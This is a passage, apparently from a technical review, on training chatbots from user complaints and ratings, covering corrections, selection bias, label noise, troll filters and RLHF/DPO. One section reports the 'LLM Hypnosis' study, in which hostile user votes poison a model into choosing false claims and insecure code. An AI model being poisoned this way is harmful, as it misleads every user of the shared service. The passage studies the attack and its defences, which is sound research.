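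### Why a judging model can prefer the uncorrected reply

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies undervalued complaints because they used language models as judges. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions of each reply directly. For real complaints, it preferred the large model's revision written without the complaint in 55% of cases and the revision written with it in 33%, and rated the rest as ties. For the small model, the figures were 52% and 35%.

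Such a preference can be reasonable when both revisions solve the problem, so the researchers selected the real cases in which only the revision based on the complaint had solved it. There were 215 such cases for the large model and 274 for the small one. The judge picked the successful revision in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In the corresponding artificial cases, it did so 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one.

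They offer two explanations. The first is that a model that can't find an error without help may also fail to notice that someone else has corrected it. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. Gemini chose correctly in 88% of cases where it could fix the error unaided, but in 72% of those where it needed the complaint. The second is that models make more changes to tone and formatting when they have no complaint to direct them, and judges tend to reward those changes.

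Another of their results favours the explanation based on style. When the judge compared a good answer with its damaged copy, and nothing else differed, it chose the good one at least 96% of the time. It could therefore recognise most of the errors, but it often missed them when the answers also differed in other ways. This also casts doubt on the title's claim that language models can't detect what users' feedback reveals.

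Another weakness of the comparison was that the judge did not receive the complaint. If the user wanted something that the request had not mentioned, the judge had no basis for preferring the revision that supplied it. Some of its apparent mistakes on real cases may therefore have been sensible judgements of the original request. In Liu's experiment, withholding the complaint from the reward model lowered the win rate on LMSYS from 48% to 19%.

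But a biased judge can't explain all of Liu's results. The answers based on complaints did not win even when the reward model's input included the complaint. GPT-4 also scored MT-Bench and WildBench with the same instructions, and training on those answers raised scores on one and lowered them on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not retrain any model, although they expect their findings to hold for training too. Their results are good evidence that complaints help a model repair a particular reply, but they don't show that the repaired replies are good training data.

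### When a valid complaint is a bad lesson

Suppose that 100 people ask a chatbot for a pasta recipe, and it gives all of them one with cheese. Five of them are vegan and reasonably complain, asking for a vegan recipe. A corrector writes a good one for each. The other 95 say nothing. Every correction for this request is therefore vegan, so a dialogue model trained only on corrections would learn to answer any request for pasta with a vegan recipe.

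The corrected replies match what the five users wanted, but they cause trouble because they go into the training data without the complaints that justified them. Training on approved replies as well, as JUICER does, would restore some recipes with cheese to the training data. But the 95 contented users gave no rating, so this depends on the satisfaction classifier labelling their silence as approval.

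Another remedy is the filter that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used, which kept about half of the real complaints. It keeps complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing essentials, and removes matters of taste, such as "Make it shorter". But the filter is applied to each complaint separately, so it can't tell whether other users would agree. A complaint that a recipe is too long is a matter of taste if one user in ten would make it, but a real fault if nine in ten would. A filter could distinguish these cases only by counting complaints across users who made similar requests.

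Even common preferences can conflict. Jin and colleagues used a language model to summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. The model classified 36% as preferring concise replies and 50% as preferring long, informative ones. Training one chatbot on both groups' complaints would push it towards both shorter and longer replies, unless it also received information about who was asking.

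### Methods that train on the text itself

Jin and colleagues supplied that information by including a summary of the user's preferences in the training input. Training then raised the probability of each rewrite relative to the original reply. As a control, they trained another model on rewrites made from scratch. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, taking the user's known preferences into account.

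| Test | Rewrites from scratch | Rewrites using the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality for the particular user | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| The same, with the user's summary supplied | 47.3% | 54.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Arena-Hard, a harder general test | 50.0% | 51.2% |

The follow-ups helped noticeably when the judge considered the individual user but hardly at all on general tests, as one would expect if many follow-ups express personal wishes. In the user-specific test, the method improved on the starting model by more than 20 points with its filter for poor rewrites, but by only 2.5 points without it. Liu and colleagues describe no comparable filter, which may partly explain why their results were worse. Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to compare the method's replies with those of the untrained model, but no human evaluation has confirmed the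 advantage over rewrites from scratch.

A different approach avoids rewriting altogether. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, object that a single score discards too much. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8. They place the feedback before the request and train the model to produce the reply that received it. The model learns which replies tend to receive which comments, including bad replies and mixed comments. To get a good reply, the developer puts praise in the place of the feedback. For a request x, a reply y and feedback c, the trained model should satisfy

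π(y | x, c) ∝ π₀(y | x) × p(c | x, y),

where π₀ is the original model and the last factor is the chance that the reply would receive that feedback. Suppose that the original model gives the Harry Styles reply a probability of 60% and a reply about fruit 40%. If users would write "Good, you stayed on topic" after 10% of the Harry Styles replies and 50% of the fruit replies, the products are 0.06 and 0.20. Asking for a reply that would earn this praise therefore produces the fruit reply 77% of the time.

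Luo and colleagues report that, in pilot experiments, the method matched or outperformed strong methods based on numerical rewards. The request for a vegan recipe would be attached as a comment to the recipe with cheese, so it would not directly give the model a vegan recipe to imitate. However, the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained with written critiques in their input may learn to follow even wrong critiques.

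The simplest of the recent methods needs neither a classifier nor a separate corrector. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, run the same model twice over a saved reply, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. Each token yᵢ of the reply then receives the score

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, c, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ],

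where x is the conversation and c the user's next message. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. In the fruit conversation, the token "Have", which begins the question about Harry Styles, might have a probability of 60% as usual and 10% once the model has the complaint. Its score would be log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. "I like watermelons too!" would score near zero, because the complaint doesn't make it less likely.

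This makes the method fairly robust to messages that aren't feedback. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, informal words such as "Hey" received strongly negative scores. When the user's next message was an unrelated arithmetic problem, all the scores were close to zero. An imperfect complaint detector would therefore do less damage than in Liu's experiment.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the part of WildChat selected for its feedback. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on all five tests, for example from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 14.0% to 15.5% on difficult prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on the difficult prompts. When Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, it gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval,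 and its score on the difficult prompts fell slightly.

These experiments never tested a model that was told only that its reply had failed, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the wording of the complaint. The method also can't separate general complaints from personal ones, so one user's "It should be vegan" would make cheese less likely in everyone's pasta recipes. Learning quickly from one user is risky in a model that many people share but useful in a personal copy. The researchers adapted a model to one simulated user, who liked short, casual replies, and after 50 exchanges its replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time.

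### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would retrain a model several times on the same conversations and change only what the rewriting model receives. That model would get the bad reply alone, the reply with a statement that it had failed, or the reply with the user's actual complaint. A fourth version, using a complaint from a different conversation, would show whether any critical-sounding text has the same effect. All versions would need the same filter, and the experiment should include both strong and weak models, because a strong model finds more of its own errors. In the artificial cases of 2026, the full complaint added 32 points for the small model but 9 for the large one.

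For programming and mathematics, automatic checks could show whether the retrained models make fewer errors, without relying on a judge's taste. Other requests need human evaluators, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in a small trial that outsiders struggled to compare long replies on specialised subjects. The people who complained can better judge whether a new reply gives them what they wanted. Other users with the same request could then say whether it suits them too. For example, a vegan recipe would satisfy the person who complained about the cheese, but most of the others would probably want the cheese.

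## Mistaken, careless and hostile feedback

The vegans who complained about the cheese were sincere, and right about what they wanted, but feedback can go wrong in four ways. Users make honest errors, such as rejecting a correct date or pressing the wrong button. They also rate only some replies, so even accurate ratings can give a false picture of the whole. Some users deliberately mislabel replies, such as by approving an insult they find funny. One user or a coordinated group may also submit many ratings to change what the chatbot tells everyone. Collecting more ratings averages out many honest errors, but it doesn't correct selective rating and may do little against a deliberate campaign.

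### Crowdworkers' check of BlenderBot 3's ratings

To check the public's ratings of BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge about 9,600 rated replies and 6,200 unrated ones. Three people judged each reply, and the majority decided.

| User's reaction | Replies in the deployment | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
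| Disliked as off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Disliked for another reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

Weighting the four kinds of dislike by their numbers gives

(21,584 × 38.4% + 2,272 × 45.8% + 26,747 × 53.2% + 5,195 × 70.5%) / 55,798 ≈ 49%.

Crowdworkers therefore considered about half of the disliked replies good.

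Two of the paper's tables give different counts of likes and dislikes. The table of deployment statistics, the source of the 4.5% rating rate given earlier, puts likes at 2.26% of the chatbot's messages and dislikes at about 2.20%. That would be roughly 62,400 likes and 60,700 dislikes. The table of crowdworker checks, reproduced above, has fewer of both, and more dislikes than likes. Either set of counts gives the same 49%. The calculations below use the crowdworker table.

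Users' dislikes were informative despite the 49% disagreement rate. If the crowdworkers' percentages hold for all 2.7 million replies, about 2.25 million were good and 495,000 were bad. Users disliked 5.8% of the bad replies and 1.2% of the good ones, so a bad reply was nearly five times as likely to get a thumbs-down. Half of the dislikes still fell on good replies because there were so many more of them. Likes were less informative. Users liked 2.0% of the good replies and 1.1% of the bad ones, and a liked reply was only seven percentage points more likely to be good than an unrated one.

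When a user dislikes a reply that crowdworkers consider good, either side may be wrong. A crowdworker might accept the Harry Styles reply as friendly small talk, but the user wanted to discuss fruit and knows that better than anyone. A user may also dislike a correct answer because it contradicts a belief, or press the button just to see what happens. Agreement among crowdworkers doesn't show that they are right, because outsiders can agree and still misjudge what the user thought, as in the earlier comparison of annotators and users.

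The 49% is therefore a rate of disagreement, and the rate of mistaken dislikes could be much lower. Users can judge better than outsiders whether a reply met their needs. Neither group can reliably judge whether a date is correct, so a developer has to look it up. A dislike that three outsiders can't understand is weak grounds for changing a model that serves everyone, even if it was justified.

Xu and colleagues found little sign that hostile users give less reliable ratings, so many people who insult a chatbot apparently still rate it sincerely. They compared ordinary conversations with those in which a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. In the flagged conversations, crowdworkers judged 35.6% of the replies that users had disliked as off topic to be good, compared with 38.8% in ordinary ones. Likes were less reliable in the flagged conversations, where 80.9% of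 liked replies were good, compared with 91.7%. But unrated replies were also worse there, so the ratings explain only part of that difference.

### Selective rating

In the same figures, users rated 6.8% of the replies that crowdworkers considered bad but 3.3% of those they considered good, so a simple count of ratings is a poor estimate of quality. Likes made up 48% of all ratings, while crowdworkers would have judged about 82% of all replies good.

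Two faults produce this 34-point gap. Crowdworkers judged 68% of the rated replies good, so about 14 points come from which replies users chose to rate. The other 20 come from users and crowdworkers judging the same replies differently.

Correcting for selection requires knowing how much more often dissatisfied users rate. Let q be the share of replies that satisfy users, r₁ the rate at which satisfied users give a rating, and r₀ the rate at which dissatisfied users do. If everyone rates honestly, the share of likes among the ratings is

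q r₁ / ( q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀ ).

If 48% of ratings are likes, the share of users who are satisfied, q, is 48% when satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often, 65% when dissatisfied users rate twice as often, and 82% when they rate five times as often. The ratings fit all three cases equally well, and collecting more of them would not help to identify the right one.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), two researchers at Cisco, tested this on simulated ratings in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took a public collection of model answers, treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality, and simulated users who rated some topics and outcomes more often than others. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models with only vague assumptions about who rates still missed by 22 to 33 points, even though they grouped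 conversations by topic. Adding rough estimates of how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

Morandi and Viswanathan say a developer can get both estimates from its own feedback counts. This seems optimistic, because many thumbs-down may mean that many users are dissatisfied or that dissatisfied users are more likely to click. It is safer to pay people to judge a random sample of rated and unrated replies, as Xu and colleagues did, and calculate the rating rates from that sample, though the estimate's accuracy then depends on the paid judgements.

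Some developers replace ratings with another signal. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) describes tools that write reports on scientific literature, where fewer than 2% of reports received a thumbs rating. The researchers instead measured success by clicks on links, and users clicked links in at least 15% of one tool's reports. Users who clicked links were also more likely to return than those who gave a thumbs-up. Clicks cover more reports than ratings do, but they are also selective, because a reader who finds the whole answer in the report doesn't need to click.

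### Which errors change the ranking of replies

A classifier trained on faulty labels can still be useful if it ranks replies correctly. JUICER, for example, only has to identify the best of 60 candidates. Whether the ranking stays correct depends on the kind of labelling error.

Let p be the true probability that a reply is good. Suppose that users mislabel good replies as bad at a rate a, and bad replies as good at a rate b. A positive label then comes either from a good reply that the user labelled correctly, with probability p(1 − a), or from a bad reply that the user mislabelled, with probability (1 − p)b. Adding the two gives

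p_noisy = (1 − a − b) p + b.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives this formula in a general form that allows a and b to differ between items. If a and b are the same for every reply and sum to less than 1, the formula is a rising straight line, so a better reply always has a higher noisy probability. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, true probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.73, 0.52 and 0.31. The order is unchanged, but the threshold between good and bad moves from 0.5 to 0.45.

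Haddad (2022) points out in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* that a developer can deal with random errors by training on the plentiful noisy labels and using a small set of reliable ones only to choose the threshold. Selective rating similarly changes the share of likes but not the ranking of replies, if the decision to rate depends only on satisfaction. For example, if dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate, a reply that satisfies 60% of users will get only 43% likes, but it will still rank above one that satisfies 50%.

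The guarantee of a correct ranking holds only for the best possible model with unlimited data; an imperfect classifier may rank some items wrongly. Satisfaction classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Haddad shows that with flipped labels, a model that ranks every item perfectly but too confidently can have a worse loss than a cautious model that ranks at random.

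Errors that depend on what the reply says can reverse the ranking altogether. Suppose that users often reject a correct but unwelcome answer and often approve a wrong but pleasing one:

| Reply | True p | a | b | Noisy p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but unwelcome | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Wrong but pleasing | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

When users consistently rate a worse reply above a better one, more ratings from the same users would only reinforce the wrong ranking. The best-known error of this kind is a preference for flattery. In the BlenderBot 3 check, crowdworkers judged 38% to 70% of disliked replies to be good, depending on the user's reason for the dislike, which suggests that users' rating errors are not spread evenly across kinds of reply.

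Not every content-dependent error does such damage. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking stays correct if mistakes are most common on borderline cases and become rarer as cases get clearer, provided that a does not rise relative to b as replies get better. The example above violates this second condition. In one experiment, they trained a model to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping 30% of the labels, mostly those of ambiguous digits. The model still classified 95.7% of new digits correctly. A user who hesitates over a mediocre reply and clicks the wrong button is therefore much less of a problem than one who reliably approves fluent nonsense.

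### Trolls and consistency checks

Ju and colleagues studied deliberate mislabelling with a benchmark in which contributors label messages as safe or unsafe. Crowdworkers wrote the messages and labelled them correctly, and the researchers then changed some of the labels to simulate "trolls", their term for careless or hostile contributors. Each contributor supplied about ten messages, and the classifier trained on only 200 in total. Its error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages was 4% when all contributors were honest and 31% when half were trolls who flipped 80% of their labels.

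The noise formula helps to explain the damage. If half of the contributors flip 80% of their labels, the average flipping rate is 40%, so a = b = 0.4 and p_noisy = 0.2p + 0.4. This preserves the ranking of messages but puts every probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Differences between messages are a fifth of their true size, so measuring them with the same precision takes at least 25 times as many labels, and the classifier's 200 examples were far too few.

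Ju and colleagues tried two ways of finding the bad labels. Both split the data into parts, train a model on all parts but one, and use it to predict the labels in the part left out. The simpler method removes every label that differs from the prediction. The other first removes everything from users who disagree with the model too often, then removes the remaining users' individual disagreements. The table gives the classifier's error rate when half of the contributors are trolls. The last column shows the error rate if the developer knew exactly which data to remove.

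| What the trolls do | No filter | Label by label | By user and label | Trolls known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with hard-to-judge messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Submit only disguised unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

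Considering the user helps because trolls tend to repeat themselves. One odd label could be a slip, but eight out of ten are unlikely to be. A gentler version gives each label the score

score = α f + (1 − α) g,

where f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose that the model gives a user's label a probability of only 0.3, and α is 0.5. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.6, and the label probably stays. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.25, and it probably goes. This version reduced the error from flipped labels to 15% instead of 12%, but did no harm when all contributors were honest. The stricter filter raised the error in that case from 4% to 5%, because it threw away some sound labels.

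Every filter failed against trolls who submitted only disguised unsafe messages and labelled them safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind. A model trained on such data learns to label disguised unsafe messages as safe, so the trolls' labels match its predictions and give no grounds for removing them.

Consistency checks can also penalise sincere users who differ from the majority. A doctor who rejects popular but outdated medical advice would repeatedly disagree with the model, as a troll would. A developer could have people review such users before removing them, at least when their disagreements concern one subject.

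The checks also need several ratings from each person. Simulated contributors gave about ten labels each, whereas BlenderBot 3 conversations with any ratings averaged between two and three. Ju and colleagues tested the approach on real data, where it identified poor messages more accurately when it took the user's other messages into account. But that test covered only 527 messages from 81 conversations, and it evaluated users' messages rather than their ratings of replies.

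### Removing unreliable users from real ratings

Xu and colleagues applied a user-level filter to the actual BlenderBot 3 ratings. They trained reward models on different sets of labels and tested how often each model agreed with crowdworkers about whether a message was good. They also tested the models on a separate set of safe and unsafe messages.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
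|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, without unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' judgements | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' judgements and filtered ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Removing unreliable users raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while paid judgements raised it by 8.1, even though the paid set was only about a quarter of the size. Adding the filtered ratings to the paid judgements gained another 0.4 points of accuracy but lost 2.8 points on safety. If the test set was the 8% of the crowdworkers' judgements that the researchers had set aside, the 0.4-point gain is a difference of seven messages at most, which could easily be chance.

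The small effect of the filter suggests that trolls were not the main source of disagreement in these ratings. Most of it probably came from selective rating, occasional slips and real differences of opinion. These are spread over many users, so a filter designed to find a few bad contributors can do little about them.

The test favours paid labels, however, because its correct answers also came from crowdworkers, whose standards may differ from users'. It also kept only messages on which all three crowdworkers agreed, which left out the difficult ones. The accuracies are not adjusted for how common each label is, so even 80.7% may be little better than always guessing "good". The comparison does show that users' ratings are a poor way to predict outsiders' judgements, but not how well each model would predict the next user's satisfaction.

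Raw ratings were still useful, because labels from a reward model trained on them improved the retrained chatbot. As a further precaution, Xu and colleagues did not train the full-sized BlenderBot 3x to imitate approved replies from conversations in which the user had written something unsafe. This also discards many good replies.

### Whether a few users can change the model for everyone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to test two assumptions that developers have often made: that one hostile user's ratings would have little effect among everyone else's, and that training on ratings changes a model's style more than its knowledge. The attacker, an ordinary user, could write prompts and vote on the replies but could not edit the replies or the training data. The researchers mixed the attacker's votes with ordinary feedback and trained open models with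 about 7 billion parameters directly on the result. Unless stated otherwise, a tenth of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

The votes changed the models' answers to other people's questions. When a model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who ran only standard tests would not have noticed the problem.

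Hostile votes influence a model's choice between two prepared answers more easily than they influence what it writes itself. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. It gave the false content only 16% of the time, even when 5,000 of the 10,000 votes were hostile. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open answers after the standard attack. The researchers suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new claim. The more realistic danger is therefore that hostile votes will shift a model towards bad habits it already has, such as writing careless code. The evidence that they can plant new claims is much weaker.

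Ordinary feedback did not dilute the attack enough to stop it. With 100 hostile examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The ordinary examples were about other subjects, so training on them did little to correct the false claim. Dilution therefore depends on how many honest users rate replies on the targeted subject, and there may be none if the subject is obscure. A consistency check would probably fail there too, for the same reason it failed against the disguised unsafe messages.

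These results come from small models and one main training method. A second method, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, produced a much smaller effect, with false choices at around 11%. Commercial services may also have safeguards that outsiders can't test. The experiment also didn't include a separate reward model like the one in BlenderBot 3x. Such a model might reduce the effect of a few odd votes, or it might spread their effect to thousands of unrated replies. Written complaints could give a hostile user more influence than votes, because a corrector like JUICER's uses the complaint to write the new reply.

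Some defences limit how much any small group can achieve. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves such a limit for its own training method. The number of votes an attacker must control to have a substantial effect grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, the attacker needs ten times as many votes, but the required share of votes falls to a tenth of what it was, so even this guarantee does not make a large service safe from a small minority. It also doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning on ratings.

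*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) considers how to combine people's judgements when some have a reason to misreport them. Even a well-meaning user who finds a reply slightly too long may give it one star out of five instead of three, to pull the average down. If nine others give it four stars, the exaggeration lowers the average from 3.9 to 3.7 but leaves the median at 4. The paper recommends combining judgements with rules harder to manipulate than averaging, modelling the differences between groups of users, and asking for more informative feedback than a single vote.

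A developer can also limit how many ratings from one account count towards training. This would weaken the attack that Hillel and colleagues simulated, in which one person supplied hundreds of votes, but not an attack that used many accounts. For sensitive subjects such as medicine, finance and computer security, it would be safer to check claims against reliable sources before training on them, however many users approved. Tests of the retrained model should cover those subjects and use both open and multiple-choice questions, since the two formats gave such different results.

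## How this differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback

Standard RLHF depends on paid annotators. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Paid annotators avoid some of the problems with the public's feedback because they judge every reply they receive, not just those that pleased or annoyed them. They also work from written instructions and have little reason to plant false claims.

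### The three stages of RLHF

The usual example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a first stage in which about 40 contractors wrote good replies and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts. JUICER does the same kind of training with gold corrections.

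In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives a reply y to a prompt x the score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first reply:

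P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [ exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If y₊ is the reply that the annotator preferred and y₋ the other one, training reduces

L = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ).

If a reply about fruit drinks scores 2 and the Harry Styles reply scores 1, the formula gives the fruit reply a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred it and 1.31 if not. The Cringe loss applies the same formula to pairs of tokens.

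A reward model trained on pairs of replies uses only the difference between their scores to predict which reply people will prefer, so scores of −5 and −6 give the same prediction as any other pair of scores one point apart. The model can therefore rank replies to one prompt, but no particular score marks the point at which a reply becomes good. A satisfaction classifier has such a point because each reply in its training data is labelled as good or not.

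The third stage needs no new human judgements. The model writes replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ].

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting version, and E is an average over prompts and the replies that π writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero at the start and grows as the model writes more replies that its starting version would rarely have written. The constant β sets how strongly this drift is penalised. Without a penalty, the model could move towards unusual replies that the reward model was not trained to score.

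The best possible trade-off between reward and drift has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the original model gives the Harry Styles reply a probability of 60% and the fruit reply 40%, and that the fruit reply scores one point higher. The fruit reply's probability rises to 64% if β is 1, to 83% if β is 0.5, and to almost 100% if β is 0.1.

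A language model has too many possible replies for anyone to calculate Z(x) directly, so Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly generates replies and makes those that score better than expected slightly more likely. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's replies to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the replies of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

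### A point-by-point comparison

| | Standard RLHF | Corrected replies, as in JUICER |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Paid annotators | Users, about replies to their own messages |
| What they judge | Several replies to one prompt | One reply at a time |
| Completeness | Annotators judge everything in the sample | Most replies have no rating, so a classifier labels them |
| Is the model shown a better reply? | Only in the first stage; later it gets a score | Yes, a gold or generated correction |
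| New replies during training | The model keeps writing and testing its own | None; the training text is fixed beforehand |
| Main costs | Annotation, and generating replies during training | Running a public service, cleaning its data and writing corrections |
| Ease of inspection | Developers can read the comparisons, but most optimised replies appear only during training | Developers can read every training reply beforehand |

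Annotators provide complete labels but must guess what someone else wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors did not write most of the prompts and may have misunderstood the customers who did. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so paid comparisons are noisy too. Users know what they wanted, although the FITS workers who supplied JUICER's data were paid to act as users.

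Comparing two replies to the same message makes it easier to see what an annotator liked, because the conversation is the same for both and can't explain the preference. A user who gives a single thumbs-up may have liked the reply, the topic or the whole conversation. But a comparison doesn't show whether the preferred reply was any good. Lambert points out that every reply in a comparison may be wrong.

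A model that tests its own replies can find better ones than any the annotators compared, if the reward model scores them highly. It can also find bad replies that the reward model scores too highly. JUICER limits this risk by fixing the training text in advance, but its dialogue model can then learn only from replies that the corrector or another chatbot has already produced.

Saved conversations also go out of date. Once a chatbot has stopped changing the subject to pop music, more training on the Harry Styles reply teaches it little, and the old logs don't contain its new mistakes. *Preference Data* recommends collecting comparisons on replies from the current model or a closely related one. In theory, a developer could correct for outdated logs by weighting each saved reply by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the old one was. *Different Feedback, Different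 Updates* (2026), which trains on logged replies, notes that an exact correction would need probabilities that its logs don't contain.

Paid comparisons are expensive. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000 and typically delivers weekly batches for six weeks. Developers have to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, and he thinks some probably spend millions of dollars on data they never use in a final model. User feedback has no price per label, but it isn't free. Xu and colleagues, for example, paid crowdworkers to help train BlenderBot 3x's reward model.

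### Where the methods overlap

A satisfaction classifier is a reward model for single replies. It learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts performance, using a public Anthropic dataset of paired replies. For one version of the training data, they randomly kept one reply from each pair, labelled it good if the annotator had preferred it and bad if not, and trained an ordinary classifier.

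They then tested how often the classifier picked the preferred reply from new pairs. Its accuracy was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. However, these labels came from annotators who had compared both replies, and every reply had a label. Neither is true of real thumbs ratings, so the gap is probably larger in practice.

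JUICER chooses corrections by best-of-n selection, which is also used in RLHF. It generates 60 candidates for each correction, keeps the one with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the dialogue model on those replies. The "reward-based learning" in FITS does much the same with the chatbot's own replies. Neither uses PPO or another method that updates the model directly from the reward, but both train it towards replies that a reward model scores highly.

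A system can work this way even if its developers call it reinforcement learning. The optimiser that Han and colleagues used repeatedly samples four replies, selects one based on reward, and updates the model on it, with a penalty for drift. JUICER instead generates its candidates only once, using a separate corrector that takes the user's complaint as input.

### Corrections as preference pairs

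A bad reply and its correction form a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show how to train on such pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution for π* given above. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which nobody could calculate, cancels. For a corrected reply c and a bad reply b, this leaves the loss

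L_DPO = −log σ( β log[ π(c | x) / π_ref(c | x) ] − β log[ π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x) ] ).

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the correction has become since training began, and the second measures the same change for the bad reply. Their difference shows how far the model has moved towards the correction. A small β allows more drift because the model has to move further to reach the same loss.

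At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the fruit reply and halves that of the Harry Styles reply, then with β = 1 the difference between the logarithms is log 4, or about 1.39, σ is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. The size of each update also depends on a weight, which is larger when the model is more wrong about the pair. Here the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without such a weight could make the model's output degenerate.

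"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports that, in experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimization (DPO) did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, writing summaries and replying to single messages. DPO is also simpler, because the model doesn't have to generate replies during training.

JUICER could have used its corrections in this way, as Jin and colleagues did with their rewrites. They also trained models to imitate the rewrites without using the original replies, and report that DPO did better on both user-specific and general tests. This supports using the bad reply as well as the correction, as JUICER's DIRECTOR variant does.

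DPO works best if π_ref resembles the model that wrote the replies, but in pairs built from user feedback, the bad replies may come from an old chatbot and the corrections from a separate corrector. When the original model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training π_ref to imitate the preferred replies. DPO also assumes that the correction is better than the original reply. If the classifier wrongly flags a good reply, DPO pushes the model away from it directly, whereas imitating the unnecessary correction does so only indirectly.

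### KTO: learning from unpaired thumbs

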